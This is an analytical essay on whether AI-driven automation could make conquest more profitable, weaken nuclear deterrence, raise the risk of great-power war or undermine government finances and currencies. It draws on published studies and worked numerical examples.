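An automated factory makes Liberman's conqueror less dependent on terror. Robots don't strike, so the occupier no longer needs the threat of starvation to keep production going. The occupier also loses little output by expelling or killing the inhabitants, which removes one of the few selfish reasons for restraint. People who no longer work in the factory can still sabotage it by cutting its cables or damaging the substation that powers it, and an automated plant may need more electricity than the one it replaced.

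Automation weakens some of Brooks's points about skilled people. An AI model that has replaced a team of engineers can't emigrate, and its new owner doesn't have to guess whether it is working. But the defenders can delete the model, or move it abroad faster than any engineer could leave. Similarly, when Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait's banks in 1990, they found that the money had already been transferred out electronically. The conqueror may also face a new supervision problem, because it would have to check whether the defenders had trained a captured model to produce faulty goods.

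Remote control strengthens Brooks's argument about dispersed production. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and sent them to Chechnya, where they wouldn't run because someone had locked them remotely. The thieves could still sell them for parts. A robot factory that needs regular authorisation from a foreign company could be disabled in the same way, and without replacement chips its output would decline even if the invader bypassed the locks.

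A great power with its own chips and AI could install them in a captured factory. General-purpose robots would make this easier, since new software might be enough to adapt them to other work. But a state that can supply the chips and AI can also build robot factories at home, so it gains relatively little from capturing one. A less advanced conqueror would gain more from a captured factory but would find it harder to keep it running.

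These obstacles would matter less if automation made supply chains shorter. Companies spread production across countries partly to use cheap foreign labour, and they would have less reason to do so if robots cost about the same everywhere. An invader that seized a country making its own chips, robots and software would capture more of the supply chain than it could by seizing any advanced economy today, but such a country would probably also be one of the hardest to invade.

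### Land rents and the record of territorial conflict

None of this protects oil, minerals or farmland. The best statistical evidence that the source of a state's wealth affects its desire for conquest comes from land rents, the income from controlling such territory.

In *Productive Pacifists*, Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) measured how much each state's economy depended on land rents over 200 years and compared this with military competition over territory. States that depended more on land rents competed more, whether they were democracies or autocracies, and this held in all 160 statistical models. The study also suggests that large conquests became rarer because the proportion of states living mainly off land fell.

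All 160 models draw on the same history, so they are not 160 separate pieces of evidence. They show that the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of method, but it could still be small. Cause is also hard to establish, because being surrounded by enemies may both keep a state fighting over borders and prevent it from developing industry.

In an exploratory analysis of World Bank data on the sectors of each economy, Castelli (2016) similarly found that more industrialised states were less often involved in fatal military conflicts, regardless of whether they were democratic or capitalist. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, territorial conflict has not disappeared, and some states dependent on resource extraction still find it profitable to take land by force.

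Whether these findings predict more conquest depends on who receives the income that workers lose. Suppose the labour share of a country's income falls from 60 to 10 percent. If most of the difference goes to the owners of factories and robots, the country still earns its income from production, and the historical pattern gives little reason to expect it to seek territory. If machines become so cheap that energy and minerals are the main limits on output, much of the difference may go to landowners as rent, and the country becomes more like those that have fought over territory. *AGI and war* assumes the second outcome when it predicts that resources will become relatively expensive. It also predicts that the sea floor will become prime real estate because of its ores, cooling water and geothermal energy.

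Oil states resemble an automated economy in that much of their income comes from property that a small workforce can operate. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait shows that such a country can attract a conqueror. Yet such invasions are unusual, and *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) notes that powerful countries no longer conquer even states whose wealth is easy to extract.

States that depend less on land aren't necessarily peaceful, either. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon, 2019) found that such states fight less over territory but invest more in forces that can operate far from home, and use them at greater distances. It proposes that they do this because they want access to distant markets. A state that lived off automated production might therefore fight over chip supplies or shipping routes without wanting to annex territory.

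### Whether cheap robot labour could bring empires back

Labour costs also affect how expensive it is to hold territory. The political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner argue that rising labour costs helped end colonial empires. In their account, a new technology lets a few states expand cheaply. As those states grow richer, they have to pay more for the soldiers and officials who hold distant territory, and they gain less from seizing land, minerals and capital. Their military advantage also fades, and eventually the colonies aren't worth keeping.

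Automation could reverse much of this. Robot guards don't have to be paid more when wages at home rise, and land and minerals would become more valuable if they were the main limit on what machines could make. In the invented example, cutting the garrison's cost from 20 to 5 raises the conqueror's yearly gain from 2.4 to 17.4, even with the labour share still at 60 percent. Cheap occupation could therefore tempt a country with an automated army to attack one that had hardly automated. Gartzke and Rohner's point about fading military advantages would probably still apply, though. If the occupied population could buy or build cheap drones, the occupier would have to replace many more of its guards and machines.

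RethinkX's advocacy piece *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) makes the ambitious claim that states could easily raise robot garrisons. It argues that a humanoid robot that stocks a warehouse could do surveillance, perimeter security or combat support with a software update and the right equipment. A country with enough robots to run its economy would then already have an enormous army.

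Guarding a pipeline against armed saboteurs is much harder than stocking shelves, even if the same robot does both jobs. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) explains why success in business may be a poor guide to success in war. Commercial AI has plenty of data, many chances to train and a legal system to rely on, whereas wars are rare, confusing and largely lawless. This objection is stronger against robot invasions than against robot garrisons, because an occupation lasts longer than a battle and would give the machines more to learn from, though the population would also be learning how to defeat them.

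### Whether autonomous weapons make attacks more likely

Robots could also reduce the cost of the invasion. The most direct study of this is *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023 and later published by RAND. It uses game theory to model how autonomous weapons (AI-controlled military robots) would affect the decision to use force when two major powers confront each other over a third country.

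According to the dissertation, such weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting and increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would give America's competitors only a slightly stronger incentive to attack a third country. If the invaded country also has robots, the attacker's odds might not improve at all.

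The model also implies that the United States should prioritise using technology to improve its chances of winning and lower the cost of mobilising over making the fighting itself cheaper. The aim is to deter an attack by making its commitment to defend the third country more credible. Cheaper military force can therefore prevent a war as well as cause one, depending on who has it and which costs it reduces.

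*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a proposed scenario. Moral arguments had the largest influence. This is some evidence against the common expectation that robots would weaken public opposition to war because fewer soldiers would die. But it comes from one country, and people may react differently to a real war in which thousands of soldiers are dying.

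Casualties may still matter to governments. Gartzke, in *Blood and Robots*, points out that leaders are less constrained from going to war if few people would die. But *The strategy and technology of conflict*, which analyses a simple bargaining game, finds that reducing the losses from conflict doesn't always make it more likely. When losses are small and striking first brings a large advantage, aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive; otherwise, it makes the other more inclined to back down. Robots that only reduced losses would therefore be less dangerous than robots that also rewarded a surprise attack.

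Even if automation makes conquest profitable, it might lead to tribute and forced concessions rather than war, since the weaker state may hand over some of its income to avoid fighting. But concessions can still lead to war if they add to the stronger state's power. Brooks, following Van Evera, uses the term "cumulative resources" for assets that help their owner take or protect other assets. A province with data centres and robot factories would be such an asset. Surrendering it would shift power further toward the stronger state, which could give the weaker state a motive for preventive war.

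## The view that nuclear weapons and the gains from growth still deter war

The arguments about preventive war and plunder both depend on a strong state being able to defeat a weaker rival and keep what it won. Critics reply that great powers can't conquer each other while each can destroy the other's cities, and that rich states have more profitable uses for their people and machines than conquest. The nuclear argument applies only where the victim, or an ally willing to defend it, has nuclear weapons. The economic argument applies to any victim, but only if the attacker's government wants material gain.

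### Why North Korea is safe from invasion

Fearon makes the nuclear argument most fully in his 2025 essay for Perry World House. Following Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, he holds that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without defeating its army first, even while losing on every battlefield. He considers this more important than the weapons' power.

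His main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now its own nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but that advantage hasn't even enabled it to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

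If this is right, faster growth doesn't let one nuclear state take over another. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so even a tenfold lead over China would be small by comparison.

In the bargaining model, both sides prefer any division of a prize to a nuclear war whose harm would far exceed the prize's value. The model doesn't predict which division they will choose, and Fearon thinks this depends on who will accept more danger. He compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, and crises between nuclear states to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or even limited nuclear damage, so a weak state that cares more can outbid a strong one. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government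 cares about removing him. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment described the same limit on American influence over Russia, which can always threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war when an issue matters enough to it.

An auction of this kind can still end in nuclear war. Fearon thinks this is more likely the more intensely both sides care about what is at stake, and he gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples.

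### Whether AI could make a nuclear war winnable

Fearon argues that AGI could undo all this only if it made a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence possible, and he considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stocks at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack realistically. If the attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and backups would cover some failures, but the attacker couldn't know how well the backups worked without launching the attack. The defender can also add decoys. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no possible computer may be able to combine sensor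 data well enough to find every hidden weapon.

Hacking the enemy's command system would disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb them or overthrow the government. Defenders can make hacking harder by disconnecting these systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

An attacker facing missile defences can choose another route. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the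 five most urgent problems if such an AI existed.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the defence loses a spending race. But if AI reduced the cost of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars for the country leading in AI, while its rival still paid 1 million per missile, the leader could afford to stop every missile the rival added. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader might then build radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people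 instead of millions.

The accounts Pimpale cites for two rocket companies don't quite support a tenfold saving. Research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale does expect components to become much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than 100,000 dollars, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. His forecast also leaves out robots, which would do much of the assembly under automated production. That makes a tenfold saving more plausible than it would be in an economy where AI does only desk work.

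But cheaper hardware doesn't solve the other problems. An attacker with more money can build spare satellites and interceptors, but it still can't rehearse the strike. Interceptors in orbit don't stop a bomb already hidden in a harbour. The rival may also learn to build weapons cheaply before the leader finishes its enormous construction programme.

Fearon's case is weaker on timing, because he expects states to respond to new threats and some responses are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI made submarines easy to find within two or three years, a state would have to rely on faster measures, such as decoys or keeping more bombers in the air.

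It also matters how certain of success an attacker would need to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of this. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)·D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If a strike has a 50 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth 102 to justify it, which is more than the attacker would lose to retaliation. At 90 percent the prize must be worth about 12, and at 99 percent about 2. A strike therefore doesn't have to be certain to succeed to tempt a government with a great deal at stake. But because a strike can't be rehearsed, no government could be confident that its chance of success was 90 percent rather than 50, and that uncertainty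 still deters a strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of a race for AGI dominates the loser completely and faces no second strike, and therefore concludes that this kind of deterrence fails in such a race. If Fearon is right, that assumption is false for nuclear powers and the formula above still applies to them.

### The dangers Fearon concedes

Fearon accepts that AGI could matter militarily. A nuclear state may not risk its cities over a small island or border district, so a rival with better weapons might seize such territory. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and early users of AI-enabled weapons might make similar gains against non-nuclear states. Better targeting might also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AGI would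 favour defenders overall once several states had it, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

A second danger is an arms race. If AI makes existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, states will build new ones or change how they deploy them, which is expensive and may cause accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that nuclear states that are less confident they can retaliate are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, including ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

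Fear during a crisis could also lead to war. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a disarming strike in peacetime, but in a tense confrontation each side may worry that the other is about to launch one. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears could make states quick to shoot even if a first strike would fail. These dangers are compatible with Fearon's main claim, since two states can stumble into a nuclear war that neither could win.

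### Why productive states gain less from conquest

Nuclear deterrence doesn't explain why the United States hasn't seized the oil of the Persian Gulf, where no state has nuclear weapons. Coe and Markowitz attribute this to how productivity affects the profits of conquest. A more productive state gives up more civilian output for each soldier or machine it sends to war, but it also needs fewer of them to win. Which effect is larger depends on whether the state's research improves civilian or military technology faster.

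For example, suppose conquering a territory worth 150 takes 100 military units, each of which could otherwise produce 2 at home. The conquest costs 200 in lost production, so it is unprofitable. If civilian productivity triples and military effectiveness doubles, the conquest takes only 50 units, but each could now produce 6 at home, so the cost rises to 300. If civilian productivity instead doubles and military effectiveness triples, the conquest takes about 33 units that could each produce 4 at home. The cost falls to about 133, and the conquest becomes profitable.

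Coe and Markowitz find that research investment has been mostly civilian since at least 1950, so rising productivity should have made conquest less profitable. They test this on the Gulf's oil and gas reserves, a very tempting target, by comparing two possible conquerors with very different productivity, the United States and Iraq. To put bounds on the profit each country could expect, they use studies of what comparable wars cost, including estimates of the Iraq War's cost to the United States and a study of the economic effects of the Iran-Iraq War.

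They find that higher productivity makes conquest less profitable, because the higher opportunity cost outweighs the saving in soldiers and machines. The reduction is large enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states.

This is a strong result because oil should favour conquest. It is easy to extract and sell without much help from the local population, so an occupier can avoid many of the problems of running a captured factory. But two countries make a small sample, and conquest can also fail for other reasons. For example, Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

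### What automation does to the calculation

Automation makes conquest cheaper if it improves military assets by a larger factor than civilian ones. Suppose taking the Gulf's oil would cost the United States twice what the oil is worth, and automation then makes American civilian assets ten times as productive. The United States would have to make its military assets more than twenty times as effective for the conquest to be worth its cost. If the oil also doubled in value, more than ten times would be enough.

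Civilian technology may stay ahead, because private companies build most AI systems for paying customers, war offers less data and practice than business does, and armed forces buy equipment slowly. But a government in an arms race might direct its best AI systems to weapons research. Pimpale expects AI to save more on defence equipment than on comparable commercial products, because defence firms spend more on paperwork and on staff with security clearances. Civilian regulation could also favour military technology if it kept robots out of hospitals and building sites but not the army.

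Faster military progress doesn't necessarily make war more attractive, because the victim may have the same robots. If both sides' military robots become ten times as effective, the attacker may need as many as before, while each one could have produced more in civilian work. The dangerous case is therefore a state whose military robots are far better than its victim's and have improved faster than its own civilian robots.

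The opportunity cost of an asset can also fall while average productivity rises. If machines take most civilian jobs, conscription reduces output only slightly because few conscripts would otherwise have produced much. Robots also have a low opportunity cost if the economy already has more of them than its energy and minerals can keep running. That shortage of energy and minerals would also make foreign land more valuable. Coe and Markowitz's argument is weakest in the same economy where high land rents give the best reason to fear a return of conquest.

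If machines can still build more machines profitably, however, a country gives up far more by going to war when growth is fast. At 30 percent growth, one robot or factory invested today, instead of being used in a five-year war, could become 3.7 by the war's end, compared with only 1.16 at 3 percent growth. High returns at home also reduce the present value of conquered territory. An oil field that earns $1 a year forever is worth about $33 when investors can earn 3 percent elsewhere, but only about $3.30 when they can earn 30 percent. The field keeps its value only if its income grows with the rest of the economy.

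A rich state may still be able to afford an unprofitable war. *The Economics of War* (2026) models two economies that roughly resemble the United States and Iran. The advanced economy can keep growing during a large military effort as long as destruction is limited, though much more slowly than in peace. The weaker economy can easily fall into a deep and lasting contraction. An automated economy that grew by 20 percent a year during a war instead of 30 percent would give up a lot of output, but its citizens might hardly notice because they would still be getting richer very quickly.

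### Industry and fatal disputes since 1960

The most direct statistical support for this view comes from the World Bank data on industrialisation mentioned earlier. In *A Modern Peace?*, Chatagnier and Castelli (2016) base their theory on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1919 argument that industrial societies would lose interest in conquest. Agrarian states grow by acquiring land, whereas industrial ones grow by reinvesting profits in better methods. Money that an industrial state spends on fighting therefore can't be invested in innovation, which they call the investment-war trade-off.

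They measure industrialisation by industry's share of GDP and ask whether a state enters a new dispute that kills at least one person. Their data cover individual states from 1960 to 2007 and pairs of states from 1960 to 2002. In three of the four analyses of individual states, the estimated chance of a new fatal dispute is about 10 to 15 percent a year for a state with no industry and around 1 percent for a state with a very high level of industry. The relationship isn't statistically significant in one of these analyses, which controls for openness to foreign capital and covers fewer years, but it is significant in all four analyses of pairs.

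The measure has a serious flaw. Chatagnier and Castelli want to separate manufacturers from states that depend on raw materials, but the World Bank series they use counts mining and oil extraction as industry, so a state with large oil fields can look highly industrialised. Other features of development, such as education or trade, could also explain part of the result.

It is also unclear whether automation would extend the pattern. Most of the estimated decline in disputes comes early in industrialisation, and the countries likely to automate first passed that stage long ago. Schumpeter's theory also relies partly on workers. He expected industry to absorb their energies and increase demand for their labour, which would give them enough political power to restrain warlike rulers. Automation would strengthen the incentive to invest but weaken the restraint that comes from workers.

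The two world wars are a problem for the theory, since Germany was highly industrialised in both. Chatagnier and Castelli, like Schumpeter, blame the wars on attitudes left over from a pre-industrial past. That may be true, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can explain almost any war between industrial states in the same way.

In the same data, nuclear powers took part in more fatal disputes. This doesn't contradict Fearon, whose argument is about invasions of nuclear states, not the wars those states fight elsewhere. But it does show that a state can be safe from conquest and still fight often.

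### States without nuclear weapons, other motives and small wars

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others depend on allies, on their own conventional forces, or on conquest being unprofitable. If one country automated far ahead of its neighbours, Fearon's argument would apply directly to few of them. Some would probably seek nuclear weapons of their own, and a rival that feared this might attack before they succeeded.

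A calculation of profit is also little help in predicting wars that governments fight for other reasons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and stayed for years at enormous expense, and Coe and Markowitz use the costs of that war to show that a rich country would lose money by taking the Gulf. Governments also fight over who rules a country, over national claims and from fear of a rising rival. Rendall and colleagues note that growth might remove much of the scarcity that causes conflict. That would help most where people want more of something that machines can produce. It would help less in a dispute over a particular territory, such as the one between China and the United States over Taiwan, because machines can't produce more of it.

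Small wars can also draw in great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) estimates this risk by multiplying four terms: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. The last term is particularly important because it is normally small. If AI reduces the success rate of these attempts from 90 to 80 percent, the failure rate doubles, and so does the risk of a great-power war.

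The Cold War gives some reassurance, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. In 1973 a war in the Middle East led to a nuclear alert, and from 1977 to 1984 American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. The record is also limited evidence, because if there were 40 such wars, no escalations would be statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 7 percent in each. American and Chinese troops did fight in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China had no nuclear weapons then, so that war fits Fearon's argument.

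Something similar could now happen in many places. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues point to the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger America's treaty with the Philippines, and to India and Pakistan, which rival great powers now back. They expect AI to make it cheaper and easier to conceal a great power's involvement, and to leave less time for diplomacy once fighting starts. But secrecy can help both patrons avoid a direct confrontation, and AI may improve early warning. They think it somewhat likely that escalation from proxy wars will make great-power war more probable, though they say the increase may be small.

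## The view that automation undermines public finances and currencies

Automation could also destabilise a country even if no one attacks it, by weakening the public finances that support its currency. According to this argument, as labour's share of income falls, the government collects less tax on wages just as displaced workers need more help. The deficit would then grow until lenders became reluctant to finance it and the government pressed its central bank to create the money. Each step makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the evidence is better for the early steps than for the last one.

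### How a revenue loss turns into debt

Economists measure public debt against GDP, a country's yearly output, because a larger economy can carry a larger debt. If d is this year's debt as a share of GDP, r the average interest rate on it, g the growth rate of GDP and s the primary surplus as a share of GDP, next year's debt ratio is

d × (1 + r)/(1 + g) − s

The interest and growth rates must either both include inflation or both exclude it. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, interest at 4 percent and growth at 2 percent, debt would rise to about 102 percent of GDP without a surplus. A surplus of about 2 percent of GDP would hold it steady. With debt at 200 percent of GDP, the surplus would have to be about 4 percent.

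Many governments are already missing this target. American federal debt is 101 percent of GDP, and the government runs a primary deficit. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from official projections in which the debt reaches 175 percent of GDP in three decades. Those projections assume AI will have only a small effect on growth in the next ten years.

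### Whether the tax base would shrink

The American labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 despite a lot of technical change, and workers displaced by machines often moved into new occupations, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington. AI hasn't clearly changed this pattern yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effects on employment and productivity still appeared small around the middle of 2026.

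This is good evidence about technologies that left most work to people, but automated production by definition would not. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, modelled three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Even on the extreme path, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, workers would still receive 45 percent of national income, down from 60 percent.

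A lower labour share reduces revenue if governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose GDP is 100, workers receive 60 and pay 30 percent in tax, and owners receive 40 and pay 15 percent. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If the labour share halves, it collects 9 + 10.5 = 19.5, a loss of 4.5 percent of GDP. If output also grew by half, revenue would rise to about 29, so the government could buy more than before. It would still run a larger deficit if its spending also grew by half.

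Official American tax rates on labour and capital are similar, but owners of capital often pay much less than the official rates. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top federal rate is 37 percent on labour income, 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. A shareholder who paid both the profit and capital gains taxes on the same profit would lose almost 40 percent of it. Many owners reduce their taxes by holding shares in retirement accounts or endowments, or by putting off selling them. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, puts the tax rate on new investment in equipment at about 6 percent. Dynan and colleagues start from its estimates and, after allowing for other kinds of capital income and for evasion, assume that the government would collect 15 percent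 of the additional capital income from AI. By comparison, the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth of households is 25.9 percent.

With rates like these, a shift of income to capital roughly halves what the government gains from AI. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, productivity growth rises by one percentage point a year and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt after thirty years is then lower than in the official projection by 49 percent of GDP, but still above its present level. If wealthy workers shared the gains, the reduction would be 94 percent of GDP, enough to bring debt below its present level.

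Economists at the Yale Budget Lab found something similar over a shorter period. In their study, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), rapid AI growth raises federal revenue in 2030 by as much as 216 billion dollars, or 3.3 percent. The gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income stayed constant. Neither study shows revenue falling, but both support the weaker claim that growth would help the budget much less than past booms did.

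Price and Suresh (2026) of RAND are more pessimistic because they also consider what happens when displaced workers don't find new jobs. The four scenarios in their paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, vary whether these workers find other jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. If the companies are monopolists, most of the lost wages become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Even if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay, the disruption would cost the budget about as much as a recession.

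If companies sell AI at cost, the profits disappear too. Firms that use cheap AI undercut their competitors, so prices and corporate tax receipts fall. Falling prices also increase the real burden of existing debt. If output grows by 2 percent while prices fall by 3 percent, GDP in dollars shrinks by about 1 percent. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and interest at 4 percent, the government would then need a surplus before interest payments of about 5 percent of GDP to keep the debt ratio steady. This is an unlikely way for a currency to collapse, though, because a central bank can create a good deal of money without causing inflation when prices are falling.

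Press reports put the revenue loss in RAND's worst case at 1.6 percent of GDP, a little under a tenth of federal revenue. That is plausible if AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price and Suresh, 2026) attributes about two-thirds of federal revenue to taxes on labour, so losing a tenth of wages would reduce revenue by about 1.1 percent of GDP. The loss would be larger if AI mainly replaced lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers, as RAND expects, because they pay higher tax rates. The paper also puts individual and payroll taxes together at 84 percent of federal revenue, but some of that money comes from dividends, capital gains and business profits.

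In the earlier example, a permanent loss of 1.6 percent of GDP would raise debt from 100 to about 117 percent of GDP in ten years. That increase would be worrying, but it isn't close to enough to cause a currency collapse. A collapse would require a loss several times larger, or one accompanied by much higher spending or interest rates.

### What displaced workers would cost

Spending could easily have a larger effect than lost revenue. According to Dynan and colleagues, a universal basic income that paid everyone in the United States 15,000 dollars a year, whether or not they work, would cost more than 5 trillion dollars a year. This is about 16 percent of GDP, ten times RAND's reported revenue loss, and nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

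Paying only displaced workers would be far cheaper. The American labour force is about 170 million people. If AI permanently put a tenth of them, or 17 million, out of work, giving each 15,000 dollars a year would cost 255 billion dollars annually, less than 1 percent of GDP. Many would have earned several times that amount before and would press for more. Americans who lose their jobs often lose their employer's health insurance, so the government would probably also face demands to pay for medical care.

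Spending on this scale would require new programmes. Existing unemployment insurance in the United States usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. In another Yale Budget Lab study, reported by Fortune (2026), moderate AI adoption slows and eventually reverses the growth of debt relative to GDP, but extra support for displaced workers could cancel the improvement.

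The timing of spending matters as well as the amount. A workshop held by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in December 2025 compared gradual adoption of AI with a "runaway" spread over five years. In the workshop report, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) warn that either path could reduce revenue from taxes on labour while social spending rises. In the runaway scenario, more of the job losses come early, so governments have less time to replace the revenue.

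### Why interest rates could rise first

Borrowing might become more expensive before any extra revenue arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the expectation of transformative AI alone should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If everyone tries to do this at once, rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

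In the standard textbook version, the real interest rate is roughly

ρ + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

where ρ measures how much people prefer having things sooner, and θ measures how quickly additional consumption loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If they come to expect 10 percent growth, it rises to 11 percent, even if nobody is any richer yet. Expecting disaster has a similar effect, because there is little point in saving for a future you may not live to see. A 2 percent yearly chance that AI would kill everyone would add about two points to the rate.

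The government wouldn't pay the higher rate on all its debt at once, because existing bonds keep their old rate until they fall due. Suppose new borrowing costs 7 percent instead of 4 and the government refinances a fifth of its debt each year. Its average rate is 4.6 percent after one year and about 6 percent after five. With growth still at 2 percent and debt at 100 percent of GDP, the government then needs a surplus of about 4 percent of GDP instead of 2. If growth reached 7 percent by that time, the debt ratio would start falling even without a surplus, so the government's problem is managing its debt until growth rises.

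Some countries might never get the growth from AI. Capital moves between countries, so an AI boom in the United States could raise interest rates in places that hardly automate. Barhoumi and colleagues consider this effect especially relevant to governments that already have large debts.

Bond markets have given this theory little support so far. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating it. Long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Barhoumi and colleagues likewise find limited evidence that markets expect extremely rapid growth from AI soon. Governments therefore aren't yet paying higher interest because of such expectations, but rates could jump if investors changed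 their minds.

The theory itself may be incomplete. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of economic growth on rates depends on what the growth provides. If it meant only more of today's goods, people would have good reason to spend early. If it meant medicines that could add decades to their lives, they might save more to afford them, which would hold rates down. Investment could raise rates, however, since companies building data centres and power stations compete with governments for the same savings.

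### What a government can do when lenders want more

A government whose debt is growing too fast can change any term in the debt equation. It can raise the surplus through new taxes and spending cuts, which are the most reliable remedy but often the least popular, particularly when many voters have just lost their jobs.

Inflation raises GDP measured in money but leaves old debts unchanged. If prices rise by 10 percent more than lenders expected, a debt of 100 percent of GDP falls to about 91 percent. Reducing debt this way works badly when repeated, because lenders who expect inflation demand higher interest to cover it.

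A government can also hold interest rates down by law, for example by making banks and pension funds buy its bonds and stopping savers from moving money abroad. If it pays 2 percent interest while prices rise by 5 percent and output by 2 percent, the debt ratio falls by almost five points a year without any surplus. Automation might make such controls harder to enforce, since savers forced to lend at 2 percent would miss the high returns on AI shares.

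Default reduces the debt directly, but much of the loss usually falls on the country's own banks and pension funds. It is also a poor solution for a government that still runs a primary deficit, which would have to pay all its bills from taxes if it could no longer borrow.

A government with debts in a foreign currency, such as dollars, has fewer of these choices. It can't print dollars, and domestic inflation doesn't reduce a dollar debt. Foreign lenders also don't have to accept a legal limit on interest rates. Unless the government has large reserves or gets help from abroad, it has to raise taxes, cut spending or default. A falling currency also makes its debt larger in local money.

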